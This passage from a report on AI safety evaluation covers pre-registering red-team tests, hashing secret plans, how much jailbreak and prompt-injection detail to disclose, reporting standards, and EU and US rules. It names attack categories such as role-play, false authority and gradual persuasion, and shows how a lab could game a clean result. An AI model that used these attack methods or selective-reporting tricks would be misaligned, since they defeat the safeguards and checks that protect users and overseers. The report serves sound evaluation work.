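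The registration on the public Open Science Framework included the hypotheses, the scoring rules and a margin of 2 percentage points, within which a difference would count as practically zero. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but inside the margin. A researcher who chose between these two standards after seeing the results could have reported either that the scaffolds made models less safe or that they made no real difference. The remaining scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points, which counts as harm by either standard.

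Several of the registered predictions failed. Gringras expected scaffolds to leave truthfulness unchanged, but one cut it by 19.3 points. Gringras also expected more needless refusals when a model criticised its own answers, but found no significant increase. Readers can see these failures because the predictions were already public.

The study also shows how much freedom evaluators have in analysing their data. Gringras listed 29 choices a researcher could make. Scoring refusals by keyword instead of with an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

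Registering a plan in advance lets readers see what changed, but it doesn't ensure that the plan is good. Gringras's paper lists nine departures from its registered plan, and the final analysis returned to the plan on four of them. The others include a different statistical model, an additional AI model, a configuration error that limited the length of some answers, and 402 alternative analyses instead of the 1,000 to 2,000 planned. The plan also contained a mistake: the questions meant to measure flattery tested factual knowledge about AI. Gringras registered replacements and kept the original questions as a control.

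Gringras used fixed benchmark questions, so the study is a precedent for registering a safety test but not for registering an adaptive attack.

### Registering before the model exists

Pre-registration works in medicine partly because the patients' results don't exist yet when the trial is registered. A researcher can more easily test an AI model in secret, keep the version of the evaluation that gives a convenient answer, and then register that version as if it were new. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that the researcher register the whole procedure, including a rule for deciding which future models are eligible, and run it on the first eligible model released afterwards.

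The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to pick out AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, presumably all written by humans. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and should have picked the later day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and noted which ones produced a false finding. In 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second, a combination that produced a false finding on one model did not do so on the next.

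Thomas and colleagues then followed their own advice and registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not produce one on Grok. Seven cases are so few that they are consistent with a success rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%. The method also detected real effects about as often as repeating the test on the same model did.

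Advance registration offers less protection when an AI lab evaluates its own model than when an outside researcher does. The lab has early versions of its next model for months, so it can try out tests before registering a plan, and a test that gives a convenient result on a near-final version will probably give the same result on the final one. If outside evaluators register their plan before the developer gives them access, both sides can confirm that the plan came before any testing.

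Registration has begun to appear in standards for reporting AI tests. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on evaluation practice and builds a reporting framework that includes preregistration of the design and a protocol written before the run. But the framework's public platform, which covers 5,816 models, fills its records automatically from published material. It leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, so readers may have to look elsewhere for the plan.

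A registration date is also of little use if nobody knows when the test took place. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test language models, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 18.4% of the papers available in full gave an explicit evaluation date. They had registered the audit, and reported that the data did not support one of their main hypotheses.

### Can anyone register an adaptive attack?

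Adaptive attackers can't write all their prompts in advance, and some of the most valuable attacks are unplanned, such as the new kind of prompt injection that OpenAI's GPT-Red discovered. If a lab had to register every prompt, it would be limited to a fixed list of old attacks.

A lab can register its evaluation in advance without specifying the attacks. Anthropic's bug bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers set ten forbidden questions and a maximum prize, and participants attacked however they liked. A registration can likewise fix the test conditions and let the attackers choose their methods.

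The budget is the easiest part to set in advance. A lab can commit to a number of attackers, attempts and hours without saying how it will use them. It can also name the categories its claim will cover and let attackers try anything within them. If attackers discover a new category during the evaluation, they should pursue it, and the lab should report the result separately from those in the planned categories.

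The plan should define a successful attack by the harm done, because the judge has to recognise successes that nobody foresaw. For example, "the answer gives usable help with a listed crime" covers any wording or method, unlike a list of forbidden phrases. The plan should also name the people or the program version that will apply the definition.

A stopping rule can be as simple as "use the whole budget, even after an attack succeeds". A rule that let the lab stop early after a run of failed attacks would favour the model. The release threshold is a number of confirmed successful attacks, or a severity, above which the lab won't release the model until it has fixed the problem and repeated the test. The lab can still decide not to release a model that passes.

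The team should still explore the model before registering its plan, because it can't choose sensible categories or budgets for a model it knows nothing about. It could spend a few weeks attacking freely, write the plan from what it learns, and then bring in fresh attackers for the registered test. The lab should report what the early attacks found but keep them out of the measured success rate. This takes more time and more people, which is a drawback for a company hurrying towards a release.

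A successful attack outside the plan is still a reason to delay the release. A series of failed attacks outside the plan deserves much less weight, because readers can't know how many other attempts the lab left out.

### Dating a secret plan

A lab may not want to publish its plan before the test, either because the plan describes dangerous attacks or because developers could train the model to pass it. It can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string.

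The lab posts the SHA-256 hash of its plan, runs the test and later releases the plan. Anyone can then hash the released plan and check that the result matches the posted hash.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) studied whether AI models can reason about imaginary laws of physics. Before each experiment, Zhang put the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts into one file, recorded its SHA-256 hash and tagged that version in git, a system that tracks changes to files. An automatic check rejects any later edit that doesn't match the hash. If a criterion turns out to be wrong, Zhang's rule is to keep the original, create a new version and flag any results that depend on it. Zhang also registered that people must step in when two AI judges disagree on more than 25% of the outputs.

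Git alone doesn't prove when someone wrote a plan, because it normally takes the date from the user's own computer. The lab needs to post the plan's hash somewhere it can't backdate the entry, such as a public registry run by someone else.

If the plan is short, outsiders may also be able to work it out from its hash. Suppose they can guess everything in it except which four of 26 attack categories the lab has chosen. There are only 14,950 possible choices, so a computer could hash every version of the plan almost instantly and find the one that matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it and to reveal that number along with the plan.

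A published hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. There are 70 ways to choose four categories out of eight, so the invented lab could write a plan for each, post all 70 hashes under different names, and reveal only a plan whose four categories came out clean. That would raise the model's chance of a clean result from 0.5% back to 14%. A registry that checked identities and allowed one main plan for each model would make this harder.

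A hash also can't show that the lab ran no other tests, or that it hadn't already run this one before writing the plan. To check either, someone outside the lab would need to see complete records of how the lab used the model. And if the lab never releases the file, readers can't use the hash to learn what the lab planned.

### A registration for the 520 attempts

The invented lab could have registered its test in about a page. This version assumes an automated attacker, which makes 520 separate campaigns affordable.

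| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The first version marked as a release candidate after the registration date, with the safeguards that users will have |
| Claim | In each of four named categories, fewer than 2.3% of attempts succeed |
| Attempt | One fresh run of the attacker, up to 20 messages long, with no memory of earlier runs. It may write and revise any attack within the category |
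| Budget | 130 attempts in each category, 520 in all |
| Success | The model gives usable help with one of the listed harms |
| Judge | Two people score every transcript separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Positive control | The attacker also makes 130 attempts in each category on an older model with known flaws. A category in which it never succeeds counts as untested |
| Stopping | The lab completes all 520 attempts, even after a success. It repeats an attempt only if the software crashes, and logs the crash |
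| Release rule | Any confirmed success blocks release. After a fix, the lab repeats the whole test and reports both runs |
| Other attacks | The lab reports attacks outside the plan separately. A success blocks release, and a failure adds nothing to the claim |
| Report | By a stated date, the lab publishes the counts for every category and every change to the plan, whatever the result |

The lab could publish most of this table straight away and post a hash of the category names and the attacker's instructions. Before filing the plan, the lab should ask an outside evaluator to criticise it, since much of the advantage of registered reports seems to come from that kind of review.

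The release rule deserves the most thought. If the rule allows no successful attacks, a model that fails 1 attempt in 100 has a 0.5% chance of passing, but a model that fails only 1 in 1,000 has a 41% chance of being held back. If the rule allows one successful attack, the safer model passes 90% of the time and the other passes 3.4% of the time. Either rule could be reasonable, depending on how serious the harm is. But a lab that had just seen one successful attack would have a reason to prefer the looser rule, so it should choose the rule before the test begins.

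## How much of the attack design must be disclosed, and to whom?

Labs often have good reasons to keep the text of their attacks secret, but those reasons seldom apply to the number of attempts, the attacker's access or the accuracy of the judge. A lab can publish these facts and let a few outsiders check the rest.

### The case for secrecy

Attackers can reuse a published attack. In Gray Swan's injection competition, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other models, so a lab that publishes an attack after fixing its own model may still put other labs' models at risk. Publishing a failed attack can also be risky. The invented lab's 520 attacks all failed on its new model, but some would probably work on an older model that people still use.

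MLCommons, which builds shared tests for AI systems, keeps its attacks secret although it invented none of them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of eight open-weight models (ones anyone can download) using twelve known jailbreak methods, but withholds the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings. A determined attacker could find the methods, because they came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. But a finished collection would save the attacker the work of building the attacks and finding out which ones succeed.

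Developers can also train on a published test. Suppose the invented lab posts its 520 prompts and another company trains its next model to refuse them all. That model would pass the test even if one in ten new attacks of the same kind still worked. A company can also train on the prompts by accident, because text posted online can end up in a model's training data.

Maple and colleagues give this kind of overfitting as one reason for secrecy. They also warn that a model may learn to recognise the form of a jailbreak and reject any prompt in that form, even a harmless one. Three of their eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to the same requests in plain form. Those models may have learned to spot jailbreaks, but they may also have been robust, misunderstood the altered prompts, or benefited from the judge's errors.

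Some tests contain dangerous knowledge. To score a model's answers about biological weapons, graders need correct answers to compare them with. Publishing the full set of questions and correct answers would teach that knowledge to the people the test is meant to guard against, even if the model were later fixed.

### Facts that give little away

These arguments are strong for prompts, transcripts and answer keys. They are much weaker for most facts about how the lab designed its test.

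| Fact about the test | What a reader can do with it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts and successes | Calculate an upper bound on the success rate | Almost nothing |
| What the attacker could see and change | Compare the test with real attacks | Almost nothing |
| The judge's error rates | Correct the reported success rate | Almost nothing |
| The judge's exact instructions | Look for harmful answers it would miss | Ways past a live filter, if the lab uses the same program there |
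| Names of the attack categories tried | See which categories are missing | A shorter list of categories to try |
| Success rate in each category | Find the model's weakest point | The category to try first |
| Prompts and transcripts | Repeat the test and rescore it | Attacks that may work on some model |

The instructions a lab gives its attackers also affect the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, time limits, and whether they give examples or define harm. The researchers then had an AI attacker follow 45 versions of five real sets of instructions and make 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they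 defined harm explicitly. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the target harm both led to more successes than descriptions in between.

The researchers deliberately varied only the kind of harm and how precisely the instructions described it. The five original texts differed in several other ways at once, so the findings on examples and definitions are less certain. The instructions were also written for people, who might respond differently from an AI attacker.

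Feffer and colleagues call results published without the instructions "uninterpretable", and want labs to disclose at least where the instructions fall on the thirteen dimensions. "Uninterpretable" is too strong when an attack is confirmed to have worked, but fairer when no attack worked, because poor instructions could explain that result. A lab could disclose this much without publishing the instructions, by stating that its attackers received 300 words with two examples and no definition of harm.

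Fear of misuse doesn't explain most of the gaps in published AI evaluations. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 reported results from AI benchmarks of all kinds. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on the length of an answer. Where a developer and an outside party both reported results for the same combination, the outsiders provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none. Few of these settings would help an attacker, so developers could publish most of them without waiting for any debate about dangerous information.

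### When a category's name is a clue

The risk of naming attack categories is often small. Suppose a model has one weak category among the 26 on a public list, and the lab's tests have ruled out four of the others. An attacker who doesn't know which four has a 1 in 26 chance of picking the weak category first. If the lab publishes the four names, the chance rises to 1 in 22. Readers also learn that the lab left 22 categories untested, which could change how they view its claim.

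A lab has a better excuse for withholding the names of its attack categories when an attack has succeeded than when all have failed. If it reports successes in one named category and none elsewhere, an attacker knows where to start. The lab could announce immediately that attacks had succeeded in one category, then name the category after fixing the problem.

A new attack is harder to describe safely, because a precise description may let a skilled reader rebuild it. OpenAI faced this problem when GPT-Red discovered a new kind of direct prompt injection. A lab could instead name the attack's class in the PIAtlas taxonomy and withhold the sub-technique. Readers would then know roughly what kind of attack had worked, but not how much of the class the lab had tried.

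Publishing averages across several models is another compromise. Maple and colleagues report that role-play and template jailbreaks, along with attacks that wrap a request in a fixed format, had the highest average success rates. Developers can use these averages to decide what to work on, but the averages don't show attackers which method to use against a particular model. They are less useful to a customer choosing between the models. Labs sometimes publish more specific figures. Google DeepMind disclosed that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a single technique less often than it resisted a general attacker, and evidently judged that the result could be public.

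Naming a harm can also reveal sensitive information. For example, a lab that lists the pathogens in its biological tests may reveal which ones it thinks its model could help with, so it has good reason to describe the group of pathogens and leave out the names.

### Three proposed standards

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They revised the criteria after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

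STREAM requires an example question and answer, but the developer may black out the dangerous parts. Its invented sample omits the name of the pathogen and about 600 words of laboratory steps. A reader can still see what kind of task the model faced, and that the question was roughly average in difficulty for the test. The sample entry on attempts to get past safeguards reports 47 jailbreaking techniques, 39 ways around content filters and 240 hours of red-team work, without describing any of the techniques.

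Under STREAM, a developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report. The developer largely decides what counts as sensitive, and may count its proprietary methods. McCaslin and colleagues designed this version of STREAM for benchmarks and caution that it isn't sufficient for red teaming.

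Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure. At L0, researchers publish everything the law allows. At L1, they publish a version with the dangerous parts removed. At L2, they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, and at L3, they delay publication until the risk has fallen or someone has found a remedy.

A committee decides whether researchers may withhold something. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. For claims used to justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a standing body with recorded minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research on people. The committee must state in writing:

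- who could misuse the material, and how
- how likely and how serious the harm is
- whether redaction or controlled access would be enough
- which level of the ladder applies
- when it will reconsider

Committee members sign by name, and a public log records what kinds of material they withheld and when they will review it again. Anyone can challenge the decision, which then goes to a second committee with at least half its members new. This is a better safeguard than leaving the decision to one company's lawyers. But a company's safety team can replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, although serious claims still need a named external reviewer. No lab has tried the system, and Navaie describes it as a proposal that still needs validation.

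Kaur offers a 22-field template for reporting a clean result, which a lab fills in separately for each category of harm. The fields include the exact number of trials, what counts as one trial, how strongly the results of related attempts correlate, and how often the same attackers succeed against a positive control. The lab must also state the strongest claim that its sample size supports. Kaur gives no rule for withholding information, but the template has little need for one because no field requires the lab to disclose a prompt.

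She says labs already hold the data. This is true of the counts but optimistic for some other fields, such as the distance between the test prompts and real attacks. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

| | STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Disclosure ladder (Navaie) | Template (Kaur) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Safety research, with the strictest rules for release decisions | Clean results |
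| Attack text or questions | One example, redacted if necessary | Public, redacted, shared privately or delayed | Not requested |
| Counts | Number of questions and test runs, with a measure of uncertainty | Successes and failures | Exact trials and successes, with upper bounds |
| Attacker | Methods used, and the effort spent getting past safeguards | Threat model and limits on the attack | Type of procedure, and its success against a positive control |
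| Judge | Who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed | Criteria for success | No separate field |
| Reason for withholding | Security risk or proprietary methods | Five written points, signed by a committee | None given |
| Who can check | An independent body that confirms the facts in the report | Vetted outsiders, and anyone who challenges the decision | Nobody named |

None of the three standards has an entry for which attack categories a lab tried and which it left out. Kaur comes closest, with a field for attack success on attack families the lab had held back. A lab could therefore comply fully with any of these standards without telling readers that it had tested four of 26 categories. A good disclosure needs Kaur's counts, STREAM's details about the judge, Navaie's reasons for secrecy, and a list of the categories tried and left out.

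### Who needs to see what

The public needs enough information to calculate a bound and notice what is missing. Most people won't do the calculation, but journalists, customers and rival researchers can do it for them. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations and found that the details they needed depended on their jobs, so their platform shows the same record in separate views for researchers and policymakers. A lab could similarly put its claim and its checker's name on the first page, followed by the supporting counts.

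Public facts can't show that the lab counted honestly. To check this, vetted researchers need the prompts, the transcripts, the judge's instructions and access to the model version the lab tested. They can then rescore the answers, see which prompts are rewordings of others, and repeat some of the attacks.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs they examined had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many of these differences probably come from different settings and don't suggest dishonesty, but they are still a good reason to let someone else repeat an important test.

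Auditors and governments need material that even vetted researchers shouldn't have. They should see the most hazardous questions and answers, along with records of every test the lab ran, including those it didn't report. Governments may also have classified knowledge that helps them judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

If the public can't see the evidence, the auditor's statement has to be more specific than "We reviewed the lab's testing," which is almost worthless. An auditor could address three separate doubts by writing, "We read all 520 transcripts, agreed that every attack had failed, and found no unreported tests." As the safecracker example showed, a clean result is much stronger evidence once readers trust that the test was capable. A trusted auditor could give them that confidence without publishing any of the attacks.

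Every extra reviewer increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with three reviewers and 18% with 20. A lab might accept an 18% risk for prompts that draw out rude replies, but it should keep the group very small for anything that could help with a weapon. The lab shouldn't choose the reviewers alone, because it could then exclude its sharpest critics.

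### Publishing later

A lab can often publish an attack safely once developers have fixed the weakness. Outsiders can then rescore old tests to check the lab's track record, but too late to help anyone judge the original release. The published prompts also lose most of their value as a future test, because developers can train on them.

Even after a lab fixes a weakness in its newest model, the attack may still work on its older models or a competitor's. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so an attack on it may keep working for years. Before publishing an attack, the lab should at least warn other developers whose models it might affect and give them time to respond.

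A lab that promises to publish its attack design once doing so is safe can easily end up never publishing it. Of the three standards, only Navaie's ladder deals directly with delayed publication. It requires the committee to set a date or condition for reconsidering a restriction, and outsiders can object if the restriction continues past that point. A date is better than a condition that only the lab can assess. When the date arrives, the committee can extend the restriction, but it must give its reasons again.

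### Tests that the lab never sees

An independent body can hold the test, so that the lab has no attacks to withhold. Kaur recommends such held-out test sets because published ones stop being informative once developers have trained on them. SecureBio already keeps a private set of tasks for this reason. MLCommons divides the prompts for its main safety benchmark, more than 24,000 in each supported language, between a public practice set and a private official set. If a model gave unsafe answers to 1% of the practice prompts and 5% of equally difficult official ones, it would probably have learned the practice set.

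A test is difficult to keep secret when the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can record every prompt. The independent body needs either an enforceable promise from the developer not to look at the prompts or new prompts for each round. Open-weight models are easier to test in secret, since the body can run them on its own computers.

Outsiders can judge a secret test if its owner publishes the design. Maple and colleagues disclose that they began with 24 harmful requests for each of eleven kinds of harm. A reader can use this to calculate a 95% upper confidence bound of 11.7% on a jailbreak method's success rate for one kind of harm if the model resisted the method on all 24 requests. The researchers also disclose that they tested only single messages, excluded one of the twelve methods from the analysis because of a problem with the judge, and found that AI judges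 tended to mark safe answers as unsafe.

The body that holds the test also needs checking, because an error in a secret prompt could go unnoticed for years. Maple and colleagues keep their evidence so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review it. Maple's co-authors include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, so the benchmark is independent of any one developer but not of the industry. A fixed set of private prompts also cannot replace testing by an attacker who adapts to the model.

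### A disclosure for the 520 attempts

The invented lab could publish the following page without revealing an attack. The page is written as if the lab ran the test it had registered, and the extra results are invented.

| Item | Public entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The released version, with the safeguards that users have |
| Harms | Usable help with any of ten listed crimes |
| Categories tried | Role-play, disguised wording, false claims of authority, and gradual persuasion |
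| Categories not tried | The other 22 on a named public list, and all combinations |
| Attacker | An automated program that sees the model's replies but not its internal workings. Two engineers spent four weeks preparing it |
| Attempts | In each category, 13 fresh runs for each crime, with up to 20 messages in a run. This makes 130 runs in each category and 520 in all |
| Successes | None in any category |
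| Judge | Two people, with a third to settle disagreements. They caught 96 of 100 harmful answers that the lab had mixed in as a check |
| Positive control | On an older model, the same program succeeded in 52, 39, 26 and 13 of 130 runs in the four categories |
| Related attempts | Agreement between runs for the same crime was 0.1 on the older model, where 1 means identical results |
| Earlier testing | Seven attacks succeeded before the registered test. The lab fixed the causes |
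| Claim | In each tested category, fewer than 3.7% of runs succeed, with 95% confidence |
| Withheld | Prompts, transcripts and the program's instructions, because some attacks still work on the older model |
| Checked by | A named evaluator, paid by the lab, which read all 520 transcripts and agreed that every attack had failed |
| Next review | In 12 months, or when the lab withdraws the older model, if that is sooner |

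Once the lab fills in the page, it can no longer honestly claim the 2.3% limit it registered, even though the test hasn't changed. That limit assumed independent attempts and a perfect judge. But the 13 runs for each crime are related, and a beta-binomial calculation with an agreement of 0.1 raises the limit to 3.5%. Accounting for the answers the judges missed raises it to 3.7%.

The page settles several doubts about the original announcement. It shows that each attempt was a fresh run, not one of many messages in four long campaigns. It also shows that the judges miss few harmful answers and that the attacker can break a weak model in all four categories. It lists the categories the lab skipped, and someone outside the lab has confirmed the count.

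Other doubts remain. The older model may have had much cruder flaws than the new one, and the lab hasn't measured how often the program breaks an acceptable model. The evaluator read the transcripts it received but didn't search for unreported tests. If the true success rate were as high as 3.7%, an attacker with 50 independent runs would have an 85% chance of getting through at least once. Publishing all 520 prompts would not change that figure. To address that risk, the lab would have to make more attempts or rely on safeguards that its test didn't measure.

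## What do laws and voluntary commitments require?

None of the main laws and commitments adopted by late 2026 would stop a lab from publicly citing secret tests as evidence that its model is ready for release. The European Union comes closest, because companies that follow its code of practice must show the regulator much of what they withhold from the public. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, but not whether its model is safe.

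### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones on the market. The main testing duty, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, has been in force since August 2025. It requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The duty falls on the provider, so the invented lab could meet it with its own red team if its methods were good enough.

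The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more specific. It is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and its safety chapter is meant for very few companies. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed it would cover 5 to 15 providers.

Before release, a company that has signed the Code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must explain how the company ran and scored its evaluations, what the tasks were, how the company tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what access and resources the testers had. This covers most of what the hypothetical lab withheld. The company must also justify its view that the risks are acceptable and say when that justification would no longer hold.

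The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few for checking whether the lab's judge scored the attacks correctly. If the judge had missed 52 successful attacks out of 520, five random transcripts would include none of them 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should when the result is clean.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A company can skip outside testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it can leave a lab relying on its own tests.

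After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe. Signatories can't train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These are strong terms for evaluators, but they apply too late to inform the original release decision.

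The company still decides whether to release the model. It sets its own risk criteria, applies them with a safety margin, and must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive details.

### California

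California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest rules apply to "large" developers (annual revenue above $500 million). A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report.

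A developer could truthfully report that no outside evaluators were involved. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties, but the statute does not require the developer to use any.

Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But these rules apply only to information that was already in the document. If the invented lab's summary says only that the lab tried four kinds of attack and none succeeded, the lab has redacted nothing, so on a plain reading it wouldn't have to explain why it left out the attempt budget or the judge.

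The law also covers only catastrophic risks, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. It usually wouldn't cover a lab's claim that its assistant won't write phishing emails.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more to a readiness claim than the law's reporting rules. Suppose a lab tests eight categories of attack that seek help with weapons and reports only the four in which no attack succeeded. That statement could be misleading even though every number in it is accurate. The lab could defend itself by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. To enforce the ban, the state would also have to learn about the other four categories. It might hear of them from an employee, since the law protects staff who assess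 serious risks and report violations to the Attorney General.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with auditing more directly. SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the state certify AI models. Certification would have helped developers defend themselves in some lawsuits, which gave labs a reason to seek outside review. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither bill, in its 2025 form, would have required outside review. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirmed that neither California nor New York required independent audits.

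### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed it in December 2025, then agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments adopted California's $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

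The amendments also changed who receives the developers' safety reports. Under the original act, the public would have seen a redacted safety protocol and the Attorney General could have read the full one. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If that office sees only what the public sees, New York has lost a useful check on redactions.

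Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). The requirement starts in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. The law also has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. According to a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft, auditors may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

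An audit "of compliance" need only establish whether a lab followed its own framework. Suppose the invented lab's framework promises 520 attacks on every new model and allows release if none succeeds. An auditor could confirm that the lab kept its promise without asking whether 520 attacks were enough or whether four categories were the right ones. A lab that expects an audit also has a reason to promise less, and in vaguer terms, because such a framework is easier to comply with.

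Even so, a compliance audit could reveal that a lab never ran a test it described, or released a model that had failed one. But audits are annual, so a model released just after one could be in use for almost a year before the next, and auditors might find the problem too late to prevent harm. The developer also hires the auditor, so the problems of selection and payment described earlier remain.

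### The White House accord

Under federal policy, testing before release is voluntary. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

On 29 September, leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

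The outside auditor's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This assessment could include attacking the model but doesn't have to. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet to develop standards. The quoted commitments don't require companies to publish their auditors' findings.

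The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. A federal law could strengthen them, but it could also displace the state laws. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The rules side by side

| | Who must test | Must the tester be independent? | What must be published | What may be withheld | Who can inspect the withheld part | Maximum penalty |
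|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The provider | Not under Article 55's testing clause. The Code adds outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Under the Code, summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive business information | The AI Office receives the full Model Report | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
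| California SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework | No | The framework, with summaries of risk assessments and results | Trade secrets and security-sensitive material | Nobody routinely, but the developer must keep it for five years | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer, under its own framework | No | A framework and transparency reports | Broadly as in California | A new state office receives reports, but not necessarily the redacted parts | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
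| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, under its own framework | No, but an independent auditor checks compliance from 2028 | As in California, plus a summary and redacted version of the audit | Broadly as in California | The auditor, as far as the audit requires | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | The company | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses its controls | Nothing specified | No limits specified | The auditor and a board committee, depending on their terms | None |

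Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the EU penalty can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A larger fine deters more only if the regulator has the staff to find violations. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit expanded to 100 people.

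### Registration and attack categories

SB 53, the Code's measures on evaluation and reporting, and the accord's commitments do not require a lab to register its test plan before seeing the results or to try a minimum range of attack categories. The law firms' accounts of the New York and Illinois acts describe neither duty.

Some rules resemble registration. A company that signs the Code must write down its criteria for acceptable risk and confirm them at least two weeks before release. It could do this before its last tests, but it can update the criteria later if it logs the change. In California, a large developer must publish the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities. If it loosens one after a bad result, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and it could release the model in the meantime. Under both sets of rules, readers or regulators may learn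 what counts as a pass without learning how many attacks the lab planned or which ones.

The Code pushes companies towards broader testing by requiring "open-ended testing" for unexpected behaviour and evaluations that are at least state of the art. If leading labs routinely test 26 attack categories, a company that tests four would struggle to call its work state of the art. But the Code doesn't say how many categories to test, so the AI Office would have to make that argument case by case.

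### The audit gap

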